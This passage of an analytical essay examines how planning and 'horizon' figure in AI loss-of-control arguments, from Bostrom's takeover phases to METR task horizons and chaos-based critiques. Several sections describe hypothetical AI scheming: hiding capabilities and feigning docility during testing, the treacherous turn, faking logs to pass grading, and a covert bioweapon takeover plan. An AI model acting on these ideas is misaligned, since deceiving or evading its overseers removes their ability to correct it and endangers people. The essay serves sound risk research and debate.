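# From strategic planning superpowers to measured task horizons in AI risk arguments

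## The four things a long horizon can mean

In writing on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by an international group of experts, notes. The best-known modern version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described a machine that could plan better than the rest of civilization. Since about 2023, many arguments have instead started from programs that run on language models and the measured length of the tasks these programs can finish.

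Old and new versions of the AI risk argument both need a planning premise, which is that the AI can make and carry out long-range plans that humans cannot stop. Both also rely on the word "horizon", which has at least four meanings that people conflate when they write of planning horizons, time horizons and long-horizon goals. A system can have a long horizon in one sense and a very short one in another.

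### What counts as losing control

Definitions of loss of control differ mainly in how hard the loss must be to undo. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two official definitions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar by defining it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2026 edition of the expert survey tightened the wording, so that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the tighter definition because it reserves the term for catastrophes, and it bases its whole incident-handling scheme on the distinction between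 "extremely costly" and "impossible".

Some definitions of loss of control are looser. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses the term when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), depends on whether the operator can still prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state. Small failures can qualify under these definitions. *Signals in the Noise* acknowledges that a chatbot that gets round a guardrail is technically a case of loss of control.

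*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition of loss of control clear enough to act on, even though California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code already give developers duties that depend on the term. It sorts cases by degree. As Uuk and colleagues summarise it, "deviation" does little harm and people can easily interrupt it, "bounded" loss of control does severe harm that people can still interrupt, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that this literature describes the loss but seldom defines control. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI gains control of anything.

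*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition the distinction that matters most for the planning premise: people may passively cede control, or AI systems may actively undermine it. Passive loss happens when companies and governments hand decisions to AI, out of competition or trust, until nobody can follow the decisions well enough to intervene. This doesn't require an AI that plans, but active loss does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists evading oversight, executing long-term plans and preventing others from taking countermeasures among the necessary abilities. The planning premise therefore belongs to arguments about severe and persistent active loss of control.

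### Model, tools, loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. METR, a research organisation, tests advanced models this way. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the testers combine a model with a "scaffold", software that gives the model tools and manages the loop.

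The model writes a command, such as one to run a program's tests. The scaffold executes the command and adds the outcome (for example, that three tests failed, with their error messages) to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another command, and the cycle repeats until the job is done or the run reaches its time or text limit. The *International AI Safety Report* describes agents as systems that act, plan and delegate towards goals with little or no human oversight.

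Suppose someone asks an agent like this to repair a badly broken piece of software. The job would take a skilled engineer 16 hours, but the agent finishes in 40 minutes. It plans only a few steps ahead at any point, and it has no goal that outlasts the session. Its "horizon" could fairly be given as 16 hours, 40 minutes, a few steps, or the end of the session.

### Task length and running time

Sixteen hours is the task length, the working time a skilled human needs to complete the task. METR uses "horizon" in this sense, as a measure of difficulty expressed in hours. It fits a curve to an agent's results on many tasks, and the agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success at a chosen rate, usually half the time. Repairing one program therefore does not give the agent a 16-hour time horizon.

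METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. It calls that a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system where, as in our repair job, each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

Forty minutes is the running time, which is how long the agent works without human intervention. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that in the longest-running sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models are only part of the cause and that existing models could work alone for longer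 than they do. Unlike task length, at least as METR measures it, running time thus depends partly on how users choose to work with an agent.

The two are easy to confuse. When the *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses whether agents could operate unattended for as long as loss of control would require, it writes that "the time horizons on which agents can autonomously operate" have doubled every seven months since 2019. That rate is METR's long-run trend for task length. In METR (2026), one of the original METR study's main authors lists common misreadings and puts this one first, explaining that the time horizon is "not the length of time AIs can work independently" but the amount of serial human labor an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write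 in one attempt what a programmer would write in several, and they need to look up less.

This mistake matters for oversight. A supervisor who checks on our agent once an hour may miss the entire session, in which the agent does work that would take an engineer two working days. Anyone who reads the 16 hours as running time would conclude that the supervisor had sixteen chances to intervene.

### Planning depth

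Planning depth is how many steps ahead a system works out consequences before it acts. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks call this the "horizon". They usually test how well the network's internal state at one step predicts what it will produce some steps later. For a language model, a step is a token, which is a word or part of a word.

The distances they find are mostly short. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined models while they wrote out their reasoning, and counted a prediction as correct if the true later token was among the five most likely. Accuracy stayed above 50% for only the next two tokens. Foresight was longer in tasks with a regular structure, such as deciding whether a count is odd or even, but the paper calls the general pattern myopic. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that the distance depends on the task. The link between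 early computation and later output faded quickly when models produced strings that obey a formal grammar, but it held or even grew stronger with distance when they had to find a path through a network.

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) uses a "planning horizon" of eight tokens, which the researchers chose in order to study how planning changes over the course of an answer, so it is not a discovered limit. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about earlier work, including a study that found the chess network Leela Chess Zero representing good moves up to three ply (single moves by either player) ahead. More importantly, looking two tokens ahead is different from planning two moves ahead in a strategy. An agent can write down a thirty-step plan in plain English and then follow it, and the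 depth of that plan has little to do with how many upcoming tokens its internal state represents. Probing studies measure one kind of planning depth, and probably not the kind that matters most for loss of control.

An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can finish a 16-hour job largely because it gets feedback as it works. It tries a fix, the tests fail, and it uses the error message to decide what to try next. Persistence and a good record of past attempts can substitute for foresight as long as mistakes are easy to recover from and nothing else changes the software while the agent is working on it.

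### Goal scope

Goal scope is how far into the future a system is trying to influence outcomes. The fullest treatment is Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), which asks whether an AI might behave well in training to gain power later. Carlsmith calls this scheming, and one of its prerequisites is a "beyond-episode goal", a goal about what happens after the training episode ends.

This depends on what an episode is, and Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds. The intuitive episode is whatever natural unit the developers have in mind, such as a game of chess for a chess-playing AI or a conversation for a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training directly pushes the model to care about consequences. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, that period may be much shorter than six months, but it cannot be longer, because consequences after July 1 could not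 have affected the adjustments to the model.

The period that developers call an episode can differ from the period over which training teaches an agent to optimize. In Carlsmith's illustration, the developers call each day an episode, and each day an agent can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. Whether training teaches the agent to sacrifice today's reward for tomorrow's depends on the algorithm. Carlsmith reports that an agent trained with policy gradients, a standard method, learns to take the 1 unit, while Q-learning has, in very simple agents, produced behaviour that optimizes across episodes.

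Even when the training episode is well understood, its length does not limit how far ahead the model's learned goals can extend. A model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes might learn exactly that goal, or it might learn to maximise gold coins over all time, which can earn just as much reward within the ten minutes. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which never selected people for their effects a trillion years from now but still produced a few who care about those effects.

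In his view, goals may not come with a time limit unless something imposes one. But training penalizes a beyond-episode goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward now for something later, and developers can deliberately search for such cases. He estimated a probability of about 25% that advanced models would scheme if they were trained with the methods of the time, pursued goals coherently and understood their own situation.

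The difference shows up in testing. Imagine a research assistant that has picked up the unwanted goal of following its curiosity, even where that is harmful. If it cares only about the current episode, a test that offers it a harmful chance to satisfy its curiosity will expose it, because it loses nothing it values by being found out. If it cares about satisfying its curiosity over all time, it has a reason to behave well on the test and avoid correction. (Carlsmith is not sure that it would; hiding has costs, and may not pay off.)

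Goal scope is partly tied to task length. Carlsmith expects commercial pressure to build models that do things like make money for a company over the next year, and developers may train such models on very long episodes. A goal that ends with the episode is not very reassuring if the episode lasts a year. But he thinks much valuable work, including research on making AI safe, may not need long-term goals. Our repair agent, for example, works on a long task with only a short-term goal.

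### A chess engine and a trading program

Older software can rank high on one of these quantities and low on another. A chess engine calculates more moves ahead than any human, against an opponent who is trying to beat it, but its goal ends with the game. A simple trading program that buys and sells by fixed rules may run unattended for years without planning anything. Its task length is also tiny under METR's rule about repeated problems, because it does one short task over and over.

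| | Task length | Running time | Planning depth | Goal scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair agent | 16 hours | 40 minutes | A few steps | End of the session |
| Chess engine | A few hours (one game) | Up to a few hours | Many moves | End of the game |
| Trading program | Minutes (one trade) | Years | None | None beyond the current trade |

Nobody expects any of the three to take over the world, and the table helps explain why. Bostrom's argument needed a system with both planning depth and goal scope, acting against people who notice and respond. He called the relevant skill a strategizing superpower. A chess engine has depth without scope. A system with a stake in the far future but little planning depth has no workable way to achieve its goals. Even a system with both still has to cope with opposition, which the repair agent never meets because broken software does not adapt to resist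 being fixed.

METR measures task length, mostly on software tasks that are self-contained, well specified and can be scored automatically. A long time horizon is evidence that an agent can sustain complicated work. Anyone who argues from this to loss of control must either establish the distant goal and the opposition separately or show that they come with long tasks.

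## Strategic planning in the classic takeover argument

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014 and again in 2016, covers the opposition in chapter 6 and the distant goal in chapter 7. Bostrom uses "superintelligence" to mean a system far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. In chapter 6, he assumes that such a system wants to take control of the world and asks whether it could. He describes the system's abilities as superpowers instead of giving it a score. He lists six tasks that would matter in a struggle for power, and says that a system has the corresponding superpower if it excels at one of them by a wide enough margin.

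### Six superpowers

| Superpower | Skills | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | Raises the system's own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities, analysis | Reaches distant goals and overcomes intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Recruits helpers, talks a guard into letting the system out, sways governments |
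| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Takes computing power, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technology, such as biotechnology | Creates weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Intellectual work that earns money | Buys influence, services and hardware |

Only the entry for strategizing mentions a distant goal and an opponent. The goal itself comes from elsewhere in the argument.

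For Bostrom, a system has a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization at the relevant task, so outperforming every individual person is not enough. A specialised AI that earned its owners several billion dollars a year would still fall four orders of magnitude short of the economic superpower. He concludes that at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time.

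This rule applies less clearly to strategizing. Bostrom spells out the combined standard for amplification, technology research and economic productivity, but compares a strategist with its "strategic rivals". His conclusion that only one agent can have each superpower requires the combined standard for all six, and *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, interprets him that way. However, it is hard to say what adding up the world's planning ability would mean, whereas we can add up its economic output. In an earlier chapter, Bostrom suggests that some kinds of strategic thinking may be hard to divide among many ordinary minds, because the parts depend on each other and nobody can check a step on its own. If he is right, all of civilization may plan little better than its best single organisation, which would make this superpower easier to attain than the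 combined standard suggests.

### The takeover, phase by phase

Bostrom's scenario has four phases. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own intelligence but at first depends on human programmers for most of the work. Strategizing plays little part in this phase. At most, a system already skilled at strategy could position itself so that the programmers chose it for improvement. A persuasive system might get the same result, as might one that made its owners a lot of money.

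The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. Each improvement then makes the next one easier. Intelligence amplification drives this phase and gives the system every other superpower, including strategizing, so superhuman planning results from this phase rather than causing it. Bostrom also allows the reverse, in which a master strategist with no special talent for AI research gets people to do the research for it.

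He illustrates the speed with a simple model. The rate at which intelligence *I* grows equals the effort applied to improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Suppose people supply a constant effort *c*, the difficulty falls in proportion as intelligence rises, and the system therefore doubles in capability every 18 months. Once the AI adds its own effort, which Bostrom sets equal to its intelligence, the growth rate becomes

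d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*.

Once the AI contributes as much as people do, the next doubling of its capability takes 7.5 months, and a thousandfold increase takes 17.9 months. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration, since a different assumption about difficulty would give a very different curve.

Strategizing matters most in the covert preparation phase. The AI makes a robust plan for its long-term goals, hides how capable it has become, and may pretend to be docile. It uses other superpowers for individual steps. It might persuade its guards to connect it to the internet, break out through a security flaw, or earn money and pay people to act for it. None of these superpowers can easily replace strategizing, because the AI still has to decide which step comes first, how much risk of discovery to accept, and when to stop hiding. The best substitute is technology research good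 enough that the AI only has to hide for a very short time.

Bostrom also stipulates that the AI's plan cannot be so stupid that present-day humans can foresee how it would fail. The plan can still fail, since an AI might rationally gamble on a low chance of success if it had no better option. The rule makes sense if the system plans better than we do. But it also means that a critic who finds a flaw in a particular takeover story has shown only that the AI would choose another plan, so the argument depends entirely on the assumption that the AI has the strategic planning superpower.

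In the overt implementation phase, the AI is strong enough to drop the secrecy. Bostrom describes a sudden strike with weapons, perhaps self-replicating ones, that the AI designed and hid earlier. This scenario depends mostly on technology research. Strategizing would matter more in the alternatives he mentions, such as subtly manipulating markets or hijacking political processes, though he thinks these may be unnecessarily slow. An AI certain that nobody could interfere might not attack people, but its construction projects could still kill them by destroying their habitat.

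The scenario assumes that the AI has no equal. Bostrom calls the necessary lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. For six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the first satellites, the leader was between one and 60 months ahead of the nearest follower. Even a short gap could be enough if progress speeds up near the end. Suppose an AI takes nine months to get from human level to driving its own improvement, and another three to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI starts driving its own improvement.

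### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues that developers can't rule out a takeover by testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. An AI with harmful goals may behave well just to get released, as Carlsmith's curious research assistant illustrated. In what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, the AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once humans can no longer stop it. Until then, developers would see the same record of good behaviour from a safe system and an unsafe one, and the unsafe system's record might even improve as it got smarter.

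This requires a lot of planning ability. The AI needs a goal that extends past the test, an idea of what its developers will infer from its behaviour, the restraint to pass up smaller gains, and a good enough estimate of its own strength to know when to stop waiting. It may have to fail hard tests on purpose. Some of Bostrom's variants require even more. An AI might accept being shut down because it expects the developers to build a successor with similar goals, or it might deliberately malfunction to mislead them about how such systems work.

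Another of Bostrom's variants needs much less foresight. An AI whose goal is to please its sponsor behaves well for years because good work is the only method it knows. Then it becomes smart enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It may hide the idea for a while if it is still too weak to act on it, but its earlier good behaviour was not part of a plan. Bostrom also notes that in the deceptive versions the AI is briefly vulnerable, after it first realises that it needs to hide something but before it has hidden that realisation.

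Later writers gave patience a larger role. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that work on AI risk concentrates on sudden attacks and overlooks how much an immortal machine gains by waiting. This version relies less on speed than Bostrom's, but it requires the AI to keep its goal intact and secret through decades of changes made by people.

### What Bostrom took from earlier writers

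Self-improvement is the oldest step in the argument. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one equal to a baby, and then, for a little more money, one equal to the baby Newton. People would teach this last machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Three years later, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design better machines and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

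Good compared his machine with one clever person at a time, whereas Bostrom compares his with everyone together. Good's machine also doesn't have to outwit anyone. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It then says that the machine is the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. That condition, which Vinge kept when he quoted the passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, introduces the possibility of conflict.

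The takeover argument's account of AI motives draws on Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would probably show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's 2015 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists these intermediate goals as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and acquiring resources.

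Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He gives the example of filling out a tax return, which nearly everyone has a reason to do but no drive to do. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on these questions, likewise attributed the danger to indifference rather than malice, since humans need scarce resources that an AI could use for something else.

The same 2012 paper defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent that makes brilliant plans could devote them to calculating digits of pi.

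Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* argued that people overestimate the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein, and that this gap is tiny compared with the one between Einstein and a superintelligence. The essay also gave a sample plan in which an AI works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and uses payment or trickery to get somebody to mix the vials that arrive by courier. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine that the AI uses to build better ones.

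### The argument in numbered steps

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, includes a separate premise about the AI's power, which is that a seed superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to take control of any resources on Earth, including people. This premise combines several distinct claims.

1. People can build an AI that improves its own intelligence, and may well do so.
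2. The improvement is fast enough to leave the leading AI without any close rival.
3. The leading AI becomes much better at planning than the rest of civilization. *(Planning)*
4. An AI with that ability can turn its lead into control of the world, although people will try to stop it. *(Planning)*
5. High intelligence does not guarantee goals that are good for people.
6. Almost any final goal gives such an AI reasons to acquire resources and remove threats. *(Planning, since the AI must see these reasons and act on them)*
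7. The AI will hide harmful goals until it is too late for people to intervene, so tests of its behaviour will not expose them. *(Planning)*
8. Therefore the default outcome of building such an AI is a catastrophe for humanity.

Now suppose that the AI plans only as well as a capable human organisation, such as a good intelligence service. The claim that goals are independent of intelligence (5) doesn't rely on planning skill. Hiding harmful goals (7) remains possible, because intelligence services keep secrets from hostile investigators for years. It would be harder for the AI, though, since its investigators can read its code and look at its internal workings.

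The claim about resources (6) becomes weaker. Bostrom makes it most strongly for an agent with no significant rivals, but says that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources. An AI that plans only as well as its opponents faces this kind of competition, and an open attempt to grab resources would invite retaliation.

Limiting the AI to human planning ability most weakens the claim that it could turn a lead into control (4). The United States had the atomic bomb for 49 months before the Soviet Union did, and it did not use the time to take over the world. Bostrom attributes this partly to the enormous human and political harm an attempt would have caused. He thinks a much larger technological lead would reduce that harm. He also thinks an AI would not have to worry, as human conspirators do, about informers and about being overthrown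 by each other. An AI made up of perfectly loyal parts could keep a secret plan going more easily than an organisation whose members can quit or take bribes. So an AI with merely human planning ability would still have advantages over the organisation we compared it to.

Bostrom suggests that another superpower could make up for a lack of superhuman strategic planning. Commenting on Yudkowsky's plan, he observes that a human invented all of it, so the strategy is only human-level and the superhuman contribution is the protein design. I think this is half right about what the argument needs, because writing down a plan is much easier than carrying it out when others interfere.

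The plan works because no laboratory screens the order, no police force investigates and no rival AI notices. If the AI has only ordinary planning ability, conclusion (8) therefore holds only if its technology is so far ahead that opponents never organise, or if it later becomes a superhuman planner by improving itself. Catastrophe remains possible in both cases, but showing that it is the default outcome takes further argument.

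### The evidence for superhuman planning

Bostrom did not measure planning ability, and he saw little use in measuring machine intelligence because he doubted that a superhuman score would reveal much about practical power. If we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, he argued, we would still have no idea what it could do, and it might just be a bundle of tricks for solving IQ tests. He thought better metrics might still help AI development.

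His main support is an analogy. Humans dominate the Earth because their brains have slightly more abilities than those of other animals, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Our fate might similarly depend on a machine that surpassed us. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, replied that brains grew much more before humans appeared without bringing comparable power. The analogy concerns intelligence in general and does not single out planning.

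Bostrom also compares the hardware of brains and computers. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the microprocessors of 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres per second, while signals between processors can travel at the speed of light. Software is also easy to copy, and its copies can share memories. These advantages are real and the figures are solid, but they are weak evidence of strategic ability. A faster planner can consider more options in an hour and still misjudge how a government will react to each of them. In a remark collected on organism.earth, Good gave machines the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination.

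The remaining possibility is self-improvement, which would produce the planning ability even if no existing system had it. Brundage found the arguments for a rapid intelligence explosion provocative but thought they "hardly" settled the issue. He cited the researcher Katja Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence of a strong relationship between spending on a technology and its rate of progress. Bostrom's growth model assumes a similar relationship between effort and improvement.

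### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

Yudkowsky restated the argument with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as *Book review* notes, and Yudkowsky co-founded it. One of the book's three parts is a story about an AI called Sable.

Sable is an advanced reasoning model that a company called Galvanic has just finished training, according to SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It therefore starts as a commercial product much like existing ones, rather than as a seed AI that programmers designed to rewrite itself. Sable does have some abilities that current models lack. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which explains the changes made for a video version, says that Sable reasons in raw numerical vectors instead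 of natural language, and that real models could plausibly gain such abilities within a few years. Reasoning in vectors matters for covert preparation because supervisors can read a plan that an AI writes out in English.

The attack also differs from Bostrom's. As The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts it, the AI, Sable, releases a mild, highly contagious virus that later causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that humanity will turn to it for cures. This plan demands more strategic skill than Bostrom's strike, which depends on people having no time to respond, because it works only if people respond as Sable expects.

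Yudkowsky and Soares stress that they are not predicting this particular scenario. Bostrom gave the same warning about his, similarly reasoning that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any a human could think of. So the argument still assumes largely the same planning ability, but the machine that is supposed to have it looks more familiar. MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the extinction argument written independently of the book, begins with the leading AI companies' stated aim of building AI that can do anything a human can do, from theoretical physics to handling social situations. If they succeed, their AI will be able to plan as well as an ordinary human, but it would take a separate argument to show that it could out-plan the rest of civilization.

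Critics say the book gives too little evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* says it relies on vague theory, parables and analogies, and Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also treats central parts of the case as open. The Argument offers more concrete evidence. Existing AIs sometimes answer a question by making a research plan, carrying it out, dealing with errors and writing up the results, and one of them modified a computer game for the reviewer without a mistake on its first try. But these systems, like the repair agent, faced no opposition.

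## How far better planning turns into power

The classic argument depends on a superhuman planner being able to turn its lead into control of the world. That step assumes that better planning keeps producing better results, as it does in chess, where an engine that calculates further usually beats one that calculates less. In the real world, plans can be disrupted by accidents, crowds, bad weather and other people's secrets. If these make the future unpredictable beyond some point, a planner far better than any human might get only slightly better results.

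Some critics attack the step on these grounds. Other writers think people could lose control of AI even if superhuman strategy never matters much.

### Barak and Edelman on "3-dimensional chess"

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science. But they doubt that it would gain much from long-range strategies too intricate for a human to follow, which they call three-dimensional chess.

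They divide goals into short-term and long-term ones, where "short-term" means easy to check more than quick to finish. Winning a chess game, writing software to a specification and designing a bridge are short-term goals, because someone can judge the result on its own merits. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Maximising a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has followed it. The repair agent's 16-hour job is short-term by this standard, and so is a job a hundred times as long if software can grade it.

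Barak and Edelman say that loss of control requires both that a powerful AI with long-term goals exists and that, in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals are powerful. They accept the first hypothesis for the sake of argument and dispute the second. The second matters because a hostile AI would have to beat future people who have AIs with short-term goals to do engineering, analysis and security testing. If those systems supply most of the useful power, the hostile AI's only advantage would be its strategic skill.

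Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI advisors, the other run entirely by AI. An AI advisor might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human can follow the reasoning and track the market share. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy whose only justification is an enormous tree of moves and countermoves, like a queen sacrifice in chess. The board would have to trust the strategy without understanding it, even while the company seemed to be losing. Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would do this. They also doubt that the strategy would work, because the real world is too unpredictable for plans with so many branches.

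Barak and Edelman's main evidence comes from forecasting. Elaborate simulations beat simple rules at predicting the weather a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast extends further into the future, until they do no better than a simple baseline. Barak and Edelman expect the advantage of elaborate strategic planning to shrink over time in the same way.

Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues matched to men's later occupations. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average and economists about 1.0. Mayors scored 0.6, members of parliament 0.7, and chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, although those executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers,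 about three standard deviations above the average.

The Swedish figures are weak evidence. In the same data, chief executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest, as one would expect if the skill helped. The research group AI Impacts, in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), adds that any trade-off between intelligence and another useful quality, such as charisma, would also explain the pattern. No conscript had abilities far outside the human range, so the data cannot show how much such abilities would help.

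Barak and Edelman separately argue that it is hard to train an AI on rewards that come only after many steps. Suppose an AI gets a reward only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end. It reaches the reward with probability (1 − *p*)ᴴ. If *p* is 1%, about 37% of attempts succeed over 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 over 1,000 steps, so the AI almost never finds out what works. A chess program can play millions of games and go back to any position to try another move, but a company can't rerun ten years of decisions to see what would have happened.

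They therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and see no reason why such training should consistently produce long-term goals. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned to predict one token at a time. It could in principle have made its own text easier to predict by writing "blah" over and over, which would have made a few early predictions worse but many later ones perfect. It didn't, because its training scored each prediction separately.

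One reply in the LessWrong discussion of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* describes how short-term training could give an AI longer-term goals. Suppose developers grade a coding AI on how its software performs in the first hour, and the AI learns to fake the logs. A month later, the developers discover the fakes and train the AI to stop. It may learn never to tamper with the logs, or only to avoid tampering that they would catch within a month. In the second case, they have taught it to care about a longer period than they intended.

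### A thousandfold better measurement buys twenty days

The case for diminishing returns rests on chaos, the tendency of small errors in some systems to grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. If it starts at *e*₀, then after *t* days it is

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ × 2^(*t*/2).

Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 °C that doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 3.2 °C. That takes five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. If the starting measurement were a thousand times more accurate, the error would have to double about ten more times to reach 3.2 °C, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the forecaster would gain about twenty days. Another thousandfold improvement would add only another twenty. Forecasting a whole year further would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as accurate.

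Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call these logarithmic returns and argue that they limit any intelligence, however great. Heninger (2023) gives an example in which errors grow faster. In pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. By the same arithmetic, measuring a thousand times more precisely would let us predict only between four and five more bounces.

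In real weather, reducing the starting error may extend forecasts by less than the formula implies. As Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* explains, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors grow faster at smaller scales. Suppose the first halving of the starting error extends the forecast by two days, the next by one, the next by half a day, and so on. Ten halvings then extend it by just under four days instead of twenty, and no amount of precision ever extends it by more than four.

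The limit is less certain than the chaos argument suggests, though. According to *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere*, the familiar two-week figure dates from the 1960s and was based on errors doubling every five days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, produced useful forecasts up to 27.5 days ahead when its starting conditions were adjusted to fit what the weather later did. Nobody could have made those adjustments in advance, and they also seem to have compensated partly for GraphCast's own faults. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, report that adjustments of this kind cut ten-day error by 86% on average in GraphCast, but by at most 21% when the same starting conditions were used in another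 model, Pangu-Weather.

A forecast can fail because of poor measurements or a poor model. A more intelligent forecaster with the same instruments can improve the model, and the formula doesn't limit that part of the gain. The formula also measures foresight in absolute terms, whereas a struggle for power depends on who can forecast further ahead. Twenty extra days of foresight might be decisive against an opponent who can forecast only ten days ahead.

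Nobody knows the doubling time for a market or a government. AI Impacts thinks markets are probably chaotic to some extent, but says chaos is hard to prove outside simple physical systems. The weather example therefore shows how the returns to foresight could fall sharply, but it doesn't show that they do in politics or war.

### Error that more intelligence cannot remove

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument that doesn't rely on chaos. They say that many areas have a high "irreducible error", meaning error that remains because the outcome is partly random, and that people already perform close to that limit.

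The standard way to grade probability forecasts shows what this means. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. If the true chance of an event is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

No forecaster can reduce the first term. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and someone who says 60% expects 0.22, which is only 0.01 worse.

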